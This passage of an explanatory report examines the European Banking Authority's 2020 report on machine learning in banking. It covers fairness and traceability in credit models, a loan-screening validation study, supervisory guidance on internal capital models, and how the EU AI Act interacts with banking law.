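Each group supplies half the data, but the bank refuses 15% of the good payers in group A and 25% of those in group B, possibly because more people in group B have short account histories, which give the model less information to tell good payers from bad ones. Adding another 1,000 applicants with equally short histories would do little to solve this. The bank would need more informative data about each person, such as records of rent payments.

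Even if this gap were removed, the two groups would still have different approval rates. A perfect model, which approved every good payer and nobody else, would accept 80% of group A and 60% of group B. To accept 80% of both, the bank would have to lend to 200 people in group B who would not repay. The bank can't achieve both equal treatment of good payers and equal approval rates here without making mistakes on purpose, so it has to decide which of them fairness means, and the phrase "free from bias" doesn't specify that.

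Once the bank has chosen a measure, it can test the model, though with some difficulty. It needs enough cases, because the same gap between groups of only 80 and 60 good payers could easily be due to chance. It also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and it may never have asked. As with blocked payments, it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, some banks might approve a small random sample of applicants near the threshold, accepting a few extra bad loans.

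### Repeating a past decision

Traceability means keeping a record complete enough to repeat a decision, and auditability means a reviewer can establish who did what, when and why. If a bank uses a model to refuse a customer a loan in 2026 and retires the model in 2027, she may still complain in 2029. To repeat the decision, the bank needs her application as it stood when the loan was refused, including any score it bought from an outside agency. It can't rely on her current record, because she may have moved house or corrected an error since then.

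The bank also needs the exact version of the model, the code that turned her data into inputs, and the software libraries both ran on. It should keep the approval threshold and any fixed rules that applied alongside the model. The log should contain the original score, the reasons the customer received, and the name of any employee who overrode the result. To rebuild the model as well as rerun it, the bank must also keep the training data, the settings and the random seed, the number that makes the software repeat the same random choices.

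Traceability is the easiest element to test. Each year an auditor can choose 50 old decisions, including some by retired models, and ask the bank to reproduce them. If the scores do not match, something is missing from the record.

Language models complicate the exercise because they choose each word partly at random. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the output can vary even when the input is the same. A supplier may also withdraw the version a bank used, in which case the bank may never be able to repeat the decision. The best it can do then is keep the full prompt and the original answer.

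Data protection law limits how long a bank can store all this. In the same 2023 press release, the Court of Justice said that credit agencies may not keep information about a person's release from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. The German register kept it for six months, while the agencies' own code of conduct allowed three years. The ruling covered agencies' databases, not banks' decision logs, but a bank should still set a date for deleting its logs and be able to justify that date.

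### A loan model measured against the elements

In *Baseline Validation of a Bias-Mitigated Loan Screening Model*, Danovi, Meloni and colleagues (2022) set out to use the EBA's elements to validate 5D, a system that screens loans for the Italian leasing company Alba Leasing. They count eleven elements instead of eight because they split each of the three paired headings in two, for example by separating explainability from interpretability.

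The researchers reduced 84 possible inputs to ten, leaving out credit history, gender, race and ethnicity. They trained the model on 7,289 non-performing loans that had closed between 2010 and 2021 and tested it on 63,763 outstanding loans worth more than €11.5 billion. They wanted the model to find "bad loans", the most serious category of non-performing loan, in which the borrower is insolvent or nearly so.

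The model flagged 1,461 of the 1,613 bad loans, or 91%. It cleared 55,866 of the other 62,150, or 89.9%, which the researchers round to the 90% they had set as their minimum. The remaining 6,284 loans were false alarms, so only 19% of the loans it flagged were bad. A lender that refused every flagged application would turn away more than four other borrowers for each bad loan it avoided.

These results may also overstate the model's accuracy. Danovi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ten inputs might include information that the lender updated after granting the loan. Such target leakage could account for much of the accuracy. They add that the model may not work for other lenders, and that the final outcome of the outstanding loans was still unknown. They planned to follow the system's performance from 2023 to 2027. Alba Leasing and QuantumSPEKTRAL, which holds rights in the algorithm,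 paid for the study, and employees of both were among its authors.

The study provides evidence that the model is accurate but little evidence that it is fair. Danovi and colleagues removed sensitive inputs, but they report error rates for all loans together, so readers cannot tell whether the model treats one group worse than another. The loans average about €180,000, which suggests that many borrowers were businesses, for which gender and ethnicity may have no clear meaning.

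On traceability, the researchers report that QuantumSPEKTRAL destroyed all the datasets after training, testing and validation, which they present as a data protection measure. This reduces the risk of a leak, but unless Alba Leasing kept a copy, nobody can now rebuild the model or check whether its inputs included later information. Alba Leasing could have avoided much of this conflict between data protection and traceability by keeping an encrypted copy under its own control, with a fixed deletion date after the monitoring ends in 2027.

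## How was the report received, and what followed from it?

The first published reactions to the EBA's 2020 report were mostly summaries. On the day the report appeared, Schickler (2020), in *EU banks' Big Data use must be ethical, EBA says*, wrote for the news service MLex that banks' use of big data needed to be explainable and free from bias. This sounds more like an instruction than the EBA's disclaimer allowed. Schickler also repeated the claim about two out of three banks from the EBA's press release, which went further than the EBA's survey supported.

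The law firm Proskauer pointed out that the EBA had made no policy recommendations, but still advised financial firms to consider what the report meant for their business. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, highlighted in *European Banking Authority Publishes Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics* (2020) that banks said they used mainly their own data because they doubted the reliability and accuracy of outside sources.

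The European confederation of internal auditors (ECIIA) published *Key challenges in the roll-out of Big Data and Advanced Analytics*, which closely follows the EBA's announcement and adds no opinion. Norway's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, published a notice of a few lines, *Rapport fra EBA om hovedutfordringer i forbindelse med utrulling og bruk* (2020), with a link to the EBA's press release.

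Staff from Finanstilsynet had helped the EBA draft the report, along with staff from the ECB and nine other national authorities. When these authorities later agree with the report, they are partly endorsing their own work, so their approval is weak evidence that it was right.

The report appears to have drawn little published criticism. The EBA did not hold a public consultation on it, so banking associations and consumer groups had no formal opportunity to respond. Among academics, Danovi and colleagues used the report's elements of trust when they validated their loan model. Banking associations gave the EBA more detailed views from late 2021, when it asked them about machine learning in capital models.

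### Influence on later guidance

The clearest evidence of the report's influence is in the EBA's own later work. The EBA reused the report's definitions of machine learning and advanced analytics in a discussion paper (EBA, 2021). It restated the four pillars and the elements of trust in the annex to *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), and wrote its recommendations for capital models "along these lines". The EBA therefore continued to use the framework for at least three and a half years.

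The report's influence on other authorities is harder to establish. Germany's BaFin, France's ACPR and the EU insurance authority EIOPA have all published guidance on AI that covers explainability and governance. But an expert group advising the European Commission had published a similar list of principles in April 2019, nine months before the EBA's report. The EBA and the other authorities could all have started from that list, so similarities between their documents are weak evidence that the EBA influenced the others.

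### Whether the existing rules were enough

The EBA judged in 2020 that the existing rules on IT, security and governance were sufficient "at this stage", but thought banks might need more direction on data management and ethics.

The EBA had qualified its judgement with the words "at this stage", and eight months later, in September 2020, the Commission proposed DORA, a major reform of the rules on IT. DORA has applied since January 2025. The Commission was responding to IT risk in general, so DORA doesn't prove that the EBA had misjudged machine learning.

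The EBA supplied some of the missing direction for lending in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, published in May 2020 and applied from June 2021. Under the guidelines, a bank that uses automated models to assess borrowers or decide on loans should understand the models' data, assumptions and limitations. It should have procedures to detect and prevent bias, be able to trace inputs and outputs, and regularly compare predictions with what borrowers went on to do. It should also have a way for staff to override the model.

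Much of this matches the elements of trust, but formal guidelines carry more legal force than a report. The overlap can't be credited to the report, because the EBA had begun consulting on the guidelines in June 2019 and so was working on both documents at once.

The guidelines also leave the hardest decision about fairness to the bank. An inspector can ask whether the bank checked for a gap in approval rates between groups, but the guidelines don't specify how large a gap is acceptable, or whether the bank should measure it among all applicants or only creditworthy ones.

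The EBA's 2020 report described lenders turning to social media for credit scoring. By April 2023, as the EBA noted, the provisional text of a new EU consumer credit directive prohibited lenders from using social network data to assess borrowers. The EU adopted the directive later that year.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, went furthest. It entered into force in August 2024 and classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, high-risk systems need risk management, data governance, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The EBA was therefore right that data management and ethics would need more attention, but its view that the governance rules were sufficient did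 not hold, at least for consumer credit.

A bank's duties under the Act depend on its role. If it builds and uses its own scoring model, it is both "provider" and "deployer" and has the full set of duties. If it buys the model, it is usually only a deployer, with duties such as monitoring the system, keeping logs and assessing its effects on fundamental rights before first use. A bank that substantially modifies a purchased model can become its provider. Hogan Lovells warn that this could easily happen in finance, where banks often adjust suppliers' models using their own data.

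The duties also depend on the technique. Hogan Lovells report that Commission guidance from July 2025 excludes simpler traditional statistical models from the definition of an AI system. Two banks could refuse the same applicant on the same facts, one using a simple scorecard and the other gradient boosting, and only the second would clearly have the extra duties. This is hard to reconcile with the technological neutrality the EBA wanted in 2020. Legislators have a reason for the distinction, since complicated models are harder to check, but a simple scorecard can discriminate too.

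### Machine learning in capital models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money (capital), so that owners bear losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. A bank can calculate the amount using standard weights set by law or, if its supervisor approves, its own internal ratings-based (IRB) models. By June 2024, internal models covered about 60% of the risk-weighted credit exposures of the banks that the ECB supervises directly (ECB, 2025).

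An IRB model first ranks borrowers by risk and sorts them into grades. The bank then estimates each grade's probability of default by averaging its yearly default rates over a long period. Machine learning can help with the ranking, where many pieces of information interact. It is less useful for the averaging, which is simpler and needs a long history that new kinds of data don't yet have.

In 2020 the EBA called it premature to use machine learning to calculate capital requirements. There is a good argument for being stricter about capital models than about fraud detection, because a bank often learns within weeks that a payment was fraudulent, while an error in a capital model can go unnoticed until a recession. If the true default rate in the example is 3%, a bank with 10,000 borrowers in that grade will see 300 defaults a year when it planned for 200, and other banks may be short of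 capital at the same time.

Supervisors' caution may have been one reason machine learning had made so little progress. In the 2021 discussion paper, the EBA wrote that IRB models did not differ materially from those of 15 to 20 years earlier. It cited surveys by the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, which showed that banks had moved machine learning away from regulatory uses between 2018 and 2019. The EBA thought banks might have done so because they expected supervisors to reject complex models. If so, the word "premature" would have given banks another reason not to try using such models for regulatory purposes.

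According to WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks’ machine learning use*, banks also complained that national supervisors applied the same rules differently, which left some banks at a disadvantage.

The EBA took a more open position in November 2021. When the EBA (2021) announced the discussion paper, it said it aimed to set supervisory expectations for how machine learning could comply with capital law, which it had declined to do in the 2020 report. The paper listed ways banks were already using machine learning within the rules. Some used it to build a "challenger", a rival model whose results they compared with the official model's. Others used it to choose which variables to include, or to read text about a borrower and move the borrower up or down a grade.

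### What banks told the EBA

The EBA received 14 responses, eight from associations and six from individual firms. The EBA's *Discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) lists 11 published respondents, all of them banks, financial industry associations or advisory firms, with no consumer group among them. The broad support that the EBA (2023) reported for its recommendations therefore came from the industry and its advisers.

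Their main complaint was uncertainty about what supervisors expected. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's wholesale markets, agreed with the EBA that this was one of the main obstacles. A respondent in *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* called machine learning a questionable use of resources as long as nobody could be certain that supervisors would accept it. The same respondent objected that supervisors often required human involvement, which limited how much a bank could automate.

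In VÖB's *GBIC comments on machine learning for IRB Models*, the German Banking Industry Committee disputed the EBA's starting point, arguing that machine learning is not inherently more complex than traditional methods and that complexity depends on the application. The disagreement is partly about terminology. The EBA had acknowledged that even a linear regression can become complicated, but in its discussion paper it reserved the term "machine learning" for models with many parameters.

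The responses are weak evidence of what banks were doing. The EBA warned that they reflected brief experience or only expectations. Supervisors in several countries also suspected that banks were using machine learning to value property and other collateral more often than the responses indicated.

The EBA reports that 40% of respondents used Shapley values to explain their models, but there were 14 respondents, and 40% of 14 is 5.6. The percentages it gives for the different methods (40%, 28%, 20% and 8%) would fit a total of 25 mentions, with ten for Shapley values and one for something else. They probably show each method's share of mentions rather than the share of banks that used it.

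### From "premature" to conditions

In the 2023 follow-up, the EBA recommended that banks avoid complexity in their models unless it significantly improves predictions. For example, a bank should not analyse the text of customers' emails if ordinary repayment records predict default equally well. It should also give everyone who uses the model a plain summary of what drives it. Employees who override a rating need to understand how the model behaves in that case, and should consider only information that the model has not properly taken into account.

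According to the EBA, a bank needs its supervisor's approval for an update that significantly changes how the model ranks borrowers, and it can't avoid this by splitting the update into several small ones. A model that keeps learning from each day's data would therefore be impractical as the official capital model. A challenger model can learn this way because its results don't determine the bank's capital.

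In July 2025, the ECB published a revised guide to internal models for the banks it supervises, with a new section on machine learning. The ECB wants machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The ECB (2025) explains in its questions and answers that the section covers governance, data, mathematical methods, explainability and how banks use the models, and that it applies to market risk as well as credit risk.

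These conditions resemble the EBA's recommendations, but the ECB doesn't attribute them to the EBA. It credits an EBA handbook for its revised expectations on validation, and says it added the machine learning section because the industry had asked for clarification. The ECB discussed the changes with banks at online roundtables in late 2024 and held no public consultation, so outsiders have less information about them than they had about the EBA's paper. The ECB kept the machine learning section in a later revision, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

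"Premature" therefore no longer describes the supervisors' position. Banks can ask the ECB to approve a capital model that uses machine learning, and they now know broadly what it will examine. The guide doesn't show whether many have done so. In an academic survey prompted partly by the EBA's discussion paper, Hurlin and Pérignon described machine learning as still rare in regulatory models. They noted that supporters expect it to measure credit risk better, while critics fear that opaque models could make the financial system less stable.

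### How the AI Act fits with banking law

In 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, the EBA also asked legislators to clarify that the high-risk category covered only systems used in granting credit and did not apply directly to capital models. The two are hard to separate because, under the "use test" in capital law, the ratings a bank uses to calculate its capital must also play an essential role in approving loans. Changing a lending model to comply with the AI Act could therefore also alter the capital model.

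In 2023 the EBA also argued that a well-functioning and properly governed model does not breach people's fundamental rights merely by distinguishing between them by credit risk. Yet its 2020 report had recognised that discrimination can exist without bias, as it might with a rule that favours unbroken employment. The EBA did want banks to examine non-financial variables and consider financial ones that might predict equally well. That would catch some of these cases, but accuracy is still a weaker defence against a charge of discrimination than the EBA's argument implies.

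The EBA returned to the subject after the EU AI Act became law. In January 2025 it set up a group to compare the Act's requirements for high-risk systems with EU banking and payments law, provision by provision, concentrating on credit scoring. It sent the results to the Commission in a letter, and published a factsheet on 21 November 2025. A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) summarises the letter.

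According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025), the EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, and saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines or review existing ones. Linklaters gives examples of complementary duties. The AI Act requires a bank to monitor a high-risk system, keep logs and report incidents, while banking and payments law already requires it to manage risks and keep records, and DORA requires it to report major IT incidents. As in 2020, the EBA said it was not setting supervisory expectations.

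Hogan Lovells object that two sets of rules can fit together badly even if they don't contradict each other. For some requirements, the AI Act lets a bank rely on its compliance with financial law. The EBA itself noted that the Act does not allow this for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, which financial law already regulates extensively, so banks will often have to demonstrate similar things twice.

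The purposes also differ, since capital law protects financial stability and the AI Act protects fundamental rights. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the model might correctly predict the number of defaults in each group, which would satisfy the people who validate it for capital purposes. They would have no particular reason to ask why it refused more good payers in one group, whereas someone testing for bias under the AI Act would start with that gap. The objection is therefore convincing, and the EBA's finding is narrower than it sounds, because a bank that can obey both sets of rules still can't assume that obeying one is enough.

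In response, the EBA plans to promote a common approach in 2026 and 2027 among financial supervisors and the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Linklaters reports that the European Parliament has similarly asked for guidance and closer cooperation rather than new rules. Cooperation could spare a bank from sending the same documents to two authorities in different formats. But supervisors can't add exemptions to the Act, and data protection authorities will still enforce the GDPR separately. A bank may have to assess the same credit model twice, for its effects on data protection and on fundamental rights.

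### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Banks welcomed the extra time to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. From August 2026, however, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Some banks had already begun preparing for the high-risk duties. Linklaters notes that those in the ECB's 2025 workshops were listing their AI systems and assessing their own compliance.

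The sixteen-month delay should help banks that have to test old credit models for bias or renegotiate suppliers' contracts, but it also postpones the AI Act's human oversight and data governance safeguards for loan applicants. Until those apply, applicants can still use data protection law to get an explanation of an automated refusal, as the Court of Justice has confirmed.
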